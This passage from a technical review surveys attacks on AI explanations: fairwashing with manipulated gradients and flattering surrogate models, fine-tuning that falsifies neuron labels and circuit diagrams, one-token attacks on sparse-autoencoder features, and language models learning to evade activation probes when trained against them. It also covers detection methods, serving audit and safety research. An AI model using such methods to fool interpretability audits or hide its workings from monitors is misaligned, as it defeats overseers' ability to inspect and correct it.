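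Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income and tax, and everyone pays exactly 40%. If you plot the applicants, they all lie on the line where tax is 0.4 times income. The bank's model uses income alone as its score, so its gradient is (1, 0): income matters and tax doesn't. Now add a multiple of an expression that is zero everywhere on the line:

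$$\text{new score} = \text{income} + \lambda\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}).$$

With $\lambda = -2.5$, the income terms cancel and the new score is 2.5 times tax. An applicant who earns 50,000 pays 20,000 in tax and scores 50,000 under either formula. But the gradient is now (0, 2.5), so the explanation attributes the whole score to tax. The two formulas would give different scores to someone who earns 50,000 and pays no tax, but no such applicant exists.

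So far this is harmless, since income and tax carry the same information. Anders and colleagues use the same trick to hide discrimination. Their model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They include tax as an input and add 1,000 times the expression in brackets to the model. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but gender's share of the total weight has dropped from 90% to less than 0.1%.

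For an applicant with an income of 1 on the model's scale, income adds 400.1 to the score and tax subtracts 400. The two inputs work like the cancelling decoys in an attribution graph, and an auditor can expose them the same way, by grouping income with tax and adding their signed effects. The sum is 0.1, so gender is again the largest influence.

The general theorem says how far this can go. Suppose each input has $D$ numbers and the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions. For any target explanation, there is a model that agrees with the original everywhere on the surface and whose explanation has a mean squared error of at most

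$$\frac{d}{D}$$

from the target, on a scale where the worst error is 1. In the income example, $d/D$ is 1/2, which guarantees little. For a picture with 784 pixels that varied in only 20 independent ways, it would be about 0.026, and the attacker could draw almost anything.

Anders and colleagues trained networks on three standard sets of small images to produce explanation maps showing the number 42. They penalized each network for differing from the original network's outputs and for producing maps that differed from the target image of the 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. The outputs differed from the original's by a mean squared error of about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The 42 also appeared in maps for images outside the training data.

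LIME and SHAP don't need gradients, but they have a similar weakness. Both test the model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. In 2019, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but give unbiased answers on these artificial inputs, so the explanations make the models look unbiased.

The proposed repair discards the part of an explanation that points off the surface. In the income example, this means projecting each gradient onto the line of real applicants. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2.5) both become (0.86, 0.34), so the manipulation no longer affects the explanation. The repaired explanation splits the credit between income and tax, which is reasonable because the data can't separate them.

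For images, projection removed most of the visible manipulation. Training a network to fool projected maps was also much less successful than training one to fool ordinary maps. However, the surface is hard to find. For the two simpler image sets, the researchers estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours. For the third, they had to train another network, and the process took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe doing the same for large photographs as computationally demanding and challenging.

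Attributes with only two values cause a further problem. No real person has a value between 0 and 1 in the gender column, so that gap lies off the surface, and the steep part of a model like Dimanov and colleagues' can be there. A strict projection would discard the gender direction. Treating gender as continuous would keep it, but the gradient would still be close to zero. Switching the value from 0 to 1 and comparing the outputs would be a better test.

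The theorem that Anders and colleagues proved covers three gradient-based methods, and their paper also proposes a repair for them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, overstates this result. It describes the theorem as proof that no axiomatic post-hoc method (one that explains a model after training) can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones.

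### Choosing a flattering stand-in

A company can fairwash its model without changing it. It trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the real one and presents the surrogate as the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues built a program called LaundryML to find surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. The surrogates are short lists of if-then rules, which people can read.

In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions, and the company has to explain those decisions. LaundryML scores each possible rule list by

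$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda\times\text{length}.$$

Fidelity is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the real model give the same answer, and disagreement is the remaining share. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising $\beta$ puts more weight on making the surrogate look fair. The program produces 50 rule lists for each setting, and the company can choose among them.

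The researchers chose the surrogate list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the real model. A model predicting income from census data had an unfairness of 0.13. Its chosen surrogate had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. Gender was the second most important attribute in the real model but the least important in the surrogate. For a model predicting reoffending, the model's unfairness was 0.17 and the surrogate's was 0.080, but the surrogate's fidelity was only 74.8%, so an auditor might well reject it.

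A surrogate can agree with a model on nine people out of ten and still hide its bias because few answers need to change. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate can make the two rates equal by changing 20 answers out of 200:

| Applicants | Bank approves | Surrogate approves | Approvals changed to refusals | Refusals changed to approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 50 | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
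| 100 women | 40 | 50 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 60 |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90%, and the gap of 20 percentage points is gone. Halving the gap would take only 10 changes, for a fidelity of 95%. Even an honestly built surrogate makes mistakes, because it is simpler than the model, and a misleading one can hide the gap with about as many.

Explaining a single decision is even easier to abuse, since the surrogate only has to match the model on one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women for whom the income model gave the unfavourable answer. For each woman, LaundryML found a surrogate that gave the same answer and had zero unfairness among similar people.

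In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether a surrogate tailored to one group of complainants would also work on the next, using four datasets, four types of model and three types of surrogate. They first confirmed that the attack works widely. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the real model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending. The credit card models are a weak test because the real models' unfairness was only 0.02 to 0.03 by the simplest measure.

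The surrogates generalised to people whose data had not been used to build them, with similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness. Many also worked for other types of model. One surrogate, built to explain a neural network on the income data, had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

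### What an auditor can detect

These results rule out fidelity as a test for fairwashing, whether the auditor measures it once or watches for a drop on new people. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest examining the full range of surrogates that imitate the model about equally well. If some look fair and others unfair, a company could cheat by presenting a fair-looking one. The range was wide for the income data and narrower for the reoffending data. This method measures the opportunity to fairwash but can't show that a particular company did so.

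Proving intent is hard because honest surrogates flatter unfair models too. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derive how much. Suppose a surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people the bank approves and a share $F$ of those it refuses, and that these shares are the same for men and women. If the bank approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

$$Tp + F(1-p) = F + (T-F)\,p.$$

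Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the first $F$, so the surrogate's gap is $T - F$ times the bank's gap. With $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, the surrogate's errors shrink a real gap of 20 points to 18, even though nobody has cheated.

Some shrinkage of the gap is normal, so an auditor can't treat every surrogate that looks fairer than the model as a fraud. But the researchers' conclusion that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate unless the model itself is fair is a little too strong. The formula assumes equal error rates, and a surrogate whose errors happened to favour men could show the full gap or exaggerate it.

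Their test, FRAUD-Detect, compares the surrogate's errors between groups. In the bank example, the dishonest surrogate turns down 10 of the 60 men whom the bank approved and none of the 40 women. It also approves 10 of the 60 women whom the bank refused and none of the 40 men. An honest surrogate should make each kind of error at roughly the same rate in both groups. FRAUD-Detect measures the difference in error rates with KL divergence and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The test needs only the complainants' data, the company's decisions about them and permission to query the surrogate.

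On the reoffending data, halving the apparent gap of one surrogate quadrupled the divergence. The paper then considers a company that knows about the test and searches for the fairest-looking surrogate that would pass. The real model had a gap of 0.214. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the company could show a gap of zero without triggering the alarm. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. The paper calls the detector robust based on these results, but hiding half the bias is still a substantial benefit to the company. Lowering the threshold further would restrict the company more, but would risk accusing honest companies.

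Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have had to change to get a different decision, are even harder to police because there are usually many correct ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and is refused a loan. The lender says it follows a standard rule, which is to prefer explanations that change as few details as possible. By that rule, it should tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. It would rather tell her to get a permanent job, earn €26,000 and be a year older. So it announces a different standard rule, based on the total distance between the real applicant and the hypothetical one, which ranks that explanation first.

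Hinns and colleagues found that auditors' ability to detect cherry-picking was extremely limited in practice, even with full access to the procedure. Explanations varied so much between reasonable settings that the variation often hid the effect of cherry-picking on the usual quality measures. They recommend spending less effort on detecting cherry-picking afterwards and more on fixed, reproducible procedures.

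Results are more encouraging on narrower problems. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP and tested AXE, a quality score that doesn't require knowing the true explanation. The average AXE score was always higher for the correct explanations than for the manipulated ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) deals with companies that doctor the decisions they report to an auditor. Checking those decisions against a second, imperfect source of data caught 80% of cases where the company had altered answers at random, but only 57% of those where it had shifted the scores. Neither result shows that detection would work against a company that had prepared for the test.

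An auditor can also skip explanations and test the decisions directly, but this has limits of its own. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model, which agrees with the old one only on the people the auditor checked. If the auditor can check $B$ people, the company can always increase the gap between two groups by at least

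$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group and $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company would like to reverse. Take 1,000 men, of whom the model approves 600, and 1,000 women, of whom it approves 400. The company could widen the gap by refusing the 400 approved women and approving the 400 refused men, so $N$ is 800. An auditor who checks 200 people, chosen as well as possible, still leaves room for the gap to grow by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

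This is a worst case, because it assumes a model that can memorise any set of answers. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary classifiers, it could do less damage. But Anders and colleagues exploited the same weakness, which is that checking a flexible model on some inputs does not constrain its outputs on the rest.

### The same choice with replacement models

An attribution graph also describes a stand-in, the replacement model, and several replacement models can fit the same network. A provider could probably choose among them as LaundryML chooses among rule lists. This is an inference, because the fairwashing experiments used rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, not transcoders.

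Transcoders can give different explanations of the same network, whether they differ in type or only in their random starting weights. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list three ways a provider can exploit such differences without altering the model or its data: switch to another method, change the settings, or rerun a method with a random element until it gives a convenient answer. Someone making attribution graphs could do all three. Goethals and colleagues point out that the resulting explanation is still technically correct, which makes it easy to defend.

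A provider could also copy LaundryML's objective and train a transcoder to minimise

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \text{penalty on active features} + \beta \times \text{influence of the hidden cause}.$$

The off-surface argument suggests that this could work. A transcoder is trained to match an MLP's outputs on real text, and this training doesn't determine how it responds in directions that real activations never take. This may partly explain why a transcoder's Jacobian can match the MLP's so poorly. The graph's edges depend on the transcoder's weights, so a provider could use this freedom to move influence from one feature to another.

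A transcoder is more constrained than a rule list in one respect, because it has to reproduce a long list of numbers at every layer and token, while LaundryML's surrogates had to reproduce only a single yes-or-no answer per person. Training another transcoder is also much more expensive than training another rule list. Training 50 transcoders with 2 million features each would take about 10,500 hours on a high-end chip. A large AI company could afford that, but an outside auditor who wanted to know the range of possible graphs might not.

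In another respect, the provider has an easier task. An auditor can measure a rule list's fidelity, but the local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so the auditor has to look at the error nodes instead. Something like FRAUD-Detect might help by comparing the transcoder's errors on sensitive prompts with its errors on similar harmless ones. A transcoder that reconstructs loan applications well except when they mention ethnicity would deserve a closer look. A simpler protection is for the auditor to choose the type of transcoder, the settings and the random seed before anyone has seen a graph.

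### Do these attacks only work on small models?

Defenders of attribution graphs could reply that fairwashing research is about post-hoc explanations of small models. Most of the models were small. Dimanov and colleagues used networks with at most a few hundred units for their main results, and Aïvodji and colleagues used tabular datasets covering up to about 49,000 people. Heo and colleagues did attack standard large-scale image classifiers of the time, but even those did a much narrower job than a language model does.

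Size alone may not protect a model from this kind of manipulation. The bound $d/D$ gets smaller as inputs gain dimensions, provided the data don't become more varied at the same rate, so a larger model may give an attacker more room. But a large language model also has a much wider range of behaviour to preserve. A few points of lost accuracy went almost unnoticed in an image classifier, whereas customers would complain if a provider damaged its model's coding or arithmetic. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

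Attribution graphs are post-hoc, like the explanation methods these attacks targeted. Researchers train the transcoder after the model, then draw the graph. Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues both manipulated LRP, among other methods, and LRP divides relevance backwards in much the same way as node influence.

The reply is more convincing on the details of the method. Saliency maps use the model's own gradients, which an attacker can alter without changing the model's outputs on real inputs. A graph replaces the MLPs with a transcoder. If a provider alters an MLP only for activations that real text doesn't produce, its outputs on real text stay the same. An auditor who trains a transcoder on those outputs then gets the same training data, so the altered gradients never enter the graph. To change the graph, the provider would have to change the MLPs' outputs on real text, which is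 harder to do without side effects. This protection depends on the auditor training the transcoder, and it doesn't extend to circuit methods that use the model's own gradients, such as attribution patching. Researchers have already fine-tuned vision models to change their circuits.

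## Attacks on circuits, node labels and graph network explainers

Anyone reading a circuit diagram has to trust the software's choice of nodes and the labels people gave them. Researchers have changed both in image classifiers by fine-tuning, usually lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. They changed the labels first, and changing the circuits took an attack designed specifically for them.

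### Changing the pictures behind a label

An image classifier processes a picture through layers of channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. To label a channel, people usually look at the training photographs that activate it most. They can also make a synthetic picture by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the channel's activation.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, changed which photographs most strongly activate a network's channels. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an early classifier trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, with two penalties. One penalised any change in the network's outputs, and the other pushed each channel's activation on its top ten photographs towards zero. One channel's top five photographs included four peacocks before fine-tuning;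 afterwards they were three green snakes, a tree frog and a police van. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.2%.

Weakening a channel's response to ten photographs rarely changes the network's answer, because those photographs are a tiny sample of what the channel does and later layers combine it with hundreds of other channels. The label can still change, because it depends entirely on those ten photographs.

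The attack also affected the channels' responses to other photographs. The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \text{share of pairs in the same order} - \text{share in the opposite order},$$

which is 1 if two rankings agree completely. They ranked a large set of photographs by how strongly each one activated a channel, before and after the attack. The average $\tau$ was 0.53, so about 76% of pairs kept their order, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning. The channels were therefore doing somewhat different work, and some of the change in their labels was correct.

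The researchers found little sign of what they call the whack-a-mole problem, in which a pattern pushed out of one channel reappears in another, where an auditor could still find it. They also designed a fairwashing version of the attack, meant to make the photographs that most activate a neuron look balanced between demographic groups while the model's decisions stay unfair.

Synthetic pictures are vulnerable for a different reason. The search for one starts in a predictable region of noise and passes through images unlike any photograph. As in Anders and colleagues' work on saliency maps, training on real data leaves the network's behaviour there almost free. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, used this freedom to make the search end at a picture of their choice. If $q$ is the current image and $q^t$ the target, they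 trained the gradient along the route to be

$$\gamma\,(q^t - q),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Each step of size $\epsilon$ then removes a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second penalty kept the network's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

They tried this on a weapon detector built on CLIP, a widely used image model. The researchers had trained the detector to treat assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the synthetic picture for the assault-rifle feature showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw. After the attack, it showed a penguin. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still let every assault rifle through. Its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

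Looking at real photographs would expose this attack. About 91 of the feature's top 100 photographs stayed the same, and none showed that kind of penguin.

Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 versions of one classifier that differed in depth and width, and found that the larger networks were easier to manipulate. The smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost about 2 and produced a picture much closer to the target. All 16 were tiny compared with a modern language model, but the results are direct evidence that extra capacity can help an attacker.

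### An attack on both kinds of picture

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) used an attack named ProxPulse to change both synthetic pictures and photographs, so an auditor can't use the photographs to check the synthetic pictures. The attack lost less than 1% of accuracy. Their 2024 preprint gives the method in detail.

ProxPulse tries to make every channel in a layer respond strongly to two chosen images. For a channel with activation strength $a$, the penalty is

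$$\log\left(1 + \frac{C}{a^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is a million. If $a^2$ is 1, the penalty is 13.8, and if $a^2$ is a million, it is 0.7. The attack applies this penalty to the weakest response it can find within a small distance of each target image. It therefore raises activation across a whole neighbourhood, which the search for a synthetic picture can easily reach. The fine-tuning also penalises changes in the network's outputs.

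| Network and layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average $\tau$ of photograph rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 56.5% | 56.0% | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 56.5% | 55.7% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | −0.38 |

On two larger classifiers, DenseNet-201 and ResNet-152, accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points.

The fifth AlexNet layer is the clearest case of deception. About 87% of photograph pairs kept their order, so the channels mostly functioned as before despite their new labels. In the other two layers, most pairs were reversed, so those channels had changed a great deal and their new labels may be partly right. Bareeva and colleagues similarly object that ProxPulse preserves the network's outputs but not its internal activations, so it may change the mechanism as well as the explanation.

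ProxPulse is also easy to notice, because it turned almost every synthetic picture in an attacked layer into the same pattern. An auditor would see that something was wrong, but not what the channels really did.

### From labels to the circuit itself

To see whether ProxPulse also changed circuits, Nanfack and colleagues used a method that Chris Hamblin and others published in 2022. It starts from one channel, the circuit's head, and finds the connections in earlier layers that matter most to it. In these networks a connection is a kernel, a small grid of weights linking one channel to another. Its score for a head with activation $f$ is the average over its weights $w$ of

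$$\left| w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} \right|,$$

a fast estimate of how much the head would change if the weight were zero. The method then keeps the highest-scoring kernels.

ProxPulse had little effect on these scores. For one head in AlexNet's fifth layer, the diagram showed the top four channels in each earlier layer, and at least two of each four remained in the diagram after the attack. When the researchers kept only 30% of the weights, the head's original synthetic picture came back, because pruning had removed the low-scoring weights that the false label depended on. An auditor could test for the attack by remaking the synthetic picture in a pruned network and checking whether it changes.

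This result isn't strong evidence that circuits are robust, because ProxPulse wasn't designed to change the scores. Nanfack and colleagues then built CircuitBreaker to change them, using a training objective with three parts.

- *Outputs.* A penalty for differing from the original network's outputs preserves accuracy.
- *The head's label.* The ProxPulse penalty applies to the head alone, with the head's own original synthetic picture as the target. The head should therefore still look like, say, a detector of round objects.
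- *The ranking.* For each kernel that originally scored high and each other kernel in the same layer, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{other}}),$$

where $s$ is a kernel's score. If an important kernel scores 5 and another scores 2, the penalty is 3. It disappears once the important kernel scores no higher than the other. Training can achieve this by lowering one score or raising the other.

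Each attack took fewer than five passes through the data on one consumer graphics card. The preprint mainly tests attacks on ten heads in each of three AlexNet layers, one head at a time, and also shows an example from ResNet-50. AlexNet's accuracy hardly changed, but the diagrams from before and after the attack shared few channels.

Nanfack and colleagues report in the published version that the correlation between old and new scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while the head kept its function. In the preprint, they give the same 0.6 figure for a harder attack on 30 AlexNet circuits at once, which reduced accuracy to 55.8%. One of the two circuits they illustrate from that attack changed only slightly. They describe the correlations after single attacks as weak, so an attacker may be able to push the correlation below 0.6.

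A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs of kernels are still in their original order. How much the diagram changes depends on where the other 20% are. Suppose a layer has 1,000 kernels, and an attack moves the top 100 to the bottom without reordering the rest. Then $\tau$ is 0.64, but a diagram of the top 100 would contain none of the original kernels. If the attack instead reverses the order within each block of 200, $\tau$ is 0.60 and a diagram of the top 200 doesn't change. CircuitBreaker targets the top of the list, so its effect should be closer to the first example. An auditor would learn more from the overlap among the kernels that the diagram keeps than from a correlation over all of them.

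The new diagram might also be correct, if fine-tuning moved the computation to other kernels. Nanfack and colleagues found that the pruned network reproduced the head's responses about as well as before the attack, especially with more than half of the weights kept. But a circuit with that many weights can still contain kernels that the attack demoted, so this doesn't show which kernels produce the responses. Removing the original top kernels from the altered network would be more informative. If the head stopped working, the diagram would be hiding kernels that the head depends on. The researchers' four criteria for success don't include this test.

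They checked whether channels had exchanged roles, but the result is hard to interpret. They define a ratio as a new picture's best match among all the layer's old pictures, divided by its match with the same channel's old picture. By that definition, the ratio can't be below 1, but most of the reported values are.

CircuitBreaker is best understood as evidence that the same behaviour is compatible with very different circuits. A company hiding a biased input would need a more selective attack that removed only that input from the diagram while the model still used it.

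### Changing one word of the input

Users can't fine-tune the model, but they can choose its input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much one token can change which features appear active. A sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder, reconstructs a model's activations at one point from a few active features.

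The researchers used open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced one token in a short text, or added one at the end, using a search method other researchers developed to find jailbreaks. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text, read the features at the last token, and counted how many of the most active features two texts shared.

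One token was often enough to reduce the overlap with the original text's features to 20–30%. When the researchers tried to match the features of an unrelated text, they nearly doubled the overlap with those features. They could also switch individual features on or off in more than 60% of the cases they selected, and switching off worked about 90% of the time. The attacks clearly failed only at switching on the least active features, probably because many of those never activate on any text.

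Much of this instability occurs without an adversary. Replacing one word with a synonym chosen by another language model reduced the overlap to around 70%. But this never switched any of the selected features on or off, so the deliberate search made a substantial difference.

To check whether the model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect one broad fact from its activations, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed that fact at most 4.5 percentage points more often. A monitor based on individual features could therefore miss a harmful request that the model still represents as harmful.

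The probes are a coarse check, however, because a request can remain harmful while its details change, and some features should change with those details. The researchers also didn't require the model to give the same answer. They read some of the model's summaries of the texts and found that these sometimes differed, perhaps by chance. The attacks on the feature list are strong, but they don't show that a user can change the explanation of a *fixed* output.

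### Misleading a GNN explainer with two edges

Attacks on GNN explainers do meet that condition. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds or removes at most two edges in the input graph. The GNN must still make the correct prediction, and all the edges in the original explanation must remain. The distribution of connections per node must also stay nearly the same, which makes the change hard to notice.

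Suppose a GNN flags a social-media account as malicious, and the explainer points to its links with other malicious accounts. An attacker then links the account to a few ordinary users. The GNN still flags the account, but the explainer may now point to the ordinary users, who could be flagged themselves. This is a more direct kind of slander than is possible with PageRank.

The explainers in the study give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. They adjust the weights to preserve the prediction with as few edges as possible, then keep the edges with the highest weights. The most effective attack approximates this process and looks for changes that would lower the weights of the edges in the original explanation. The attacker needs to know the explainer's objective and its output, but not its internal parameters.

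The table shows the percentage of edges in the original explanation that dropped out after two changes. The molecules come from MUTAG, a standard dataset, and the shopping network comes from OGBN-Products, a much larger one.

| Explainer | Molecules, random changes | Molecules, attack | Shopping network, random changes | Shopping network, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
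| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 7.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 31.9% |

Random changes to the molecules also did considerable damage to the explanations, so some of the attack's apparent success there came from explainers that were already unstable. The shopping network gives clearer evidence of deliberate manipulation. On an ordinary laptop, the attack took about 4 seconds per molecule and two and a half minutes per case in the shopping network.

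Checking the explanations with a different type of explainer helped only partly, because the molecules altered to fool one explainer also changed between 35% and 54% of the explanations from four others. Comparing the structure of the graphs didn't help, because every altered graph was more than 95% similar to its original. Hiding the explainer's objective weakened the attack without stopping it. Li and colleagues recommended explainers with provable guarantees, which *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) pursues.

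### What carries over to language models

The attack on labels probably carries over best, because the labels on a transcoder's features also depend on the few texts that activate them most. A provider supplying the transcoder could change a feature's response to those texts and leave most of its other responses alone. This would be harder than with AlexNet, because readers also look at which tokens the feature promotes. Readers could make it harder still by reading texts that activate the feature moderately.

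CircuitBreaker applies less directly to attribution graphs, because their scores depend on the transcoder as well as the model. If the auditor uses a public transcoder, the provider could include that transcoder in the fine-tuning and penalise the influence of the node it wants to hide. But the node might not stay hidden if the auditor trained a new transcoder.

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) comes closest to testing attribution graphs on a model with altered weights, though the edits weren't meant to deceive anyone. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and drew graphs before and after with the same cross-layer transcoder. In 20 trials, the typical replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, because much more of the computation went to error nodes. The completeness score, a less demanding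 measure, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about related facts that the edit wasn't meant to change.

An auditor who reuses an old transcoder therefore has a good chance of noticing such an edit, but only if they test the right prompts and check the more demanding score. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general encyclopedia text, didn't restore the replacement score. But these edits deliberately changed the model's answer. A provider that kept the answer fixed and also penalised large error nodes might leave a smaller trace.

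Changes in wording affect attribution graphs too. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to quiz questions and built graphs for three small models. Features sensitive to the added word gained influence, while those central to the reasoning lost it. But the answers often changed as well, with Gemma 2 2B's accuracy falling from 24% to 16% when random words were added, so the changed graphs may have been accurate.

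Ordinary rewording can be much less disruptive. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for five wordings of each question, all with the same answer. The features' activation patterns had a stability score above 0.90 in every subject area. The wordings were not chosen to disrupt the graphs, so the score is weak evidence about the worst case.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues expect transcoders to share the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, but they didn't test any. Their search could be adapted to look for a one-token change that lowers a chosen node's influence without altering the model's answer. The missing experiment on weights would adapt CircuitBreaker's ranking penalty to node influence and add it to the fine-tuning of a small language model. Researchers could then check whether the hidden node reappears in a newly trained transcoder and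 whether removing it still changes the output. An academic group could run both experiments using open models and transcoders, such as those for Gemma 2 2B.

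## What happens when training rewards a clean explanation

A developer can end up with a misleading graph without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a company learns from an attribution graph that its loan model relies on applicants' ethnicity, and wants to train this out. The graph supplies a convenient number, the total influence of the ethnicity features, so the company adds it to the training objective:

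$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times \text{influence of ethnicity}.$$

Researchers used the same kind of objective for fairwashing, though with a different motive. Training can lower the second term by making the model stop using ethnicity, which is what the company wants. It can also leave the model using ethnicity but move the effect into the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. The measured influence falls to zero either way, so the company can't tell from the score which happened.

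The objective may even favour a model that still uses ethnicity. If ethnicity helps the model match the past decisions in its training data, dropping it reduces accuracy. Suppose the task loss is 0.50 with ethnicity and 0.54 without it. Once the measured influence is zero, a model that still uses ethnicity through attention has a total loss of 0.50, while one that has dropped it has 0.54. Training may still produce the model that has dropped ethnicity, because it moves in small steps from the current weights and could reach that model first.

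Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes a short version of the argument from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes accepts this for language models, except perhaps if somebody develops a tool thorough enough to detect every unwanted thought, which attribution graphs are far from doing.

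### Training against a probe

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments with probes. Several studies have found that language models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. But *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to make models safer and found that training against probes doesn't always lead to evasion.

The researchers started with two language models that comply with harmful requests. They trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then fine-tuned the models with the probes as the only signal about harm. If $z$ is a probe's score for a token, with positive values meaning harmful, the penalty is

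$$\max(0,\; 1 + z),$$

which disappears once $z$ is −1 or lower. A second penalty kept each model close to the original on ordinary requests.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmfulness fell substantially, and the models they selected kept at least 95% of their general ability. The same method raised a third model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63 with one probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

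Some harmless answers were still poor. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests, and a large share of the answers were broken text. The probes penalised harm but gave no signal for what the model should do instead. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and its answers stayed coherent.

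New probes still worked on models that had been trained with updated probes. Given a harmful and a harmless example, they scored the harmful one higher 85% to 90% of the time, about as often as before. The main test used texts like those in the probes' training data, so it shows that the models still represent familiar kinds of harm, but it is weaker evidence about whether a probe would detect a new kind.

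The training method matters too. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that toxicity stayed detectable when they used the probe to choose which of two answers the model should prefer. Supervised fine-tuning against the probe did not have this advantage. They consider toxicity an easy case because it is visible in the output.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried a different safeguard in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own made-up facts, with probes supplying much of the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model being trained could earn more reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations.

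The full system reduced made-up facts by 58%. Ten percentage points came from the model making fewer mistakes on its own, and 35 came from inserting corrections while it was still writing the answer. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than fooling the probes, but they accept that more training could change this. Byrnes explains that if a model happens to deceive in a way the tool doesn't detect, the reward will encourage it to do so again, even if training never directly changes what the tool reads.

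Developers have a financial reason to use such rewards. Running the probes over the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking the same answers using a large language model with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

An attribution graph would be harder to use safely in this way, because updating a probe takes little computation, while updating a transcoder could mean repeating a long training run. A developer would be tempted to keep the old transcoder throughout, which is equivalent to using the fixed probes that failed.

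### Using the tool less directly

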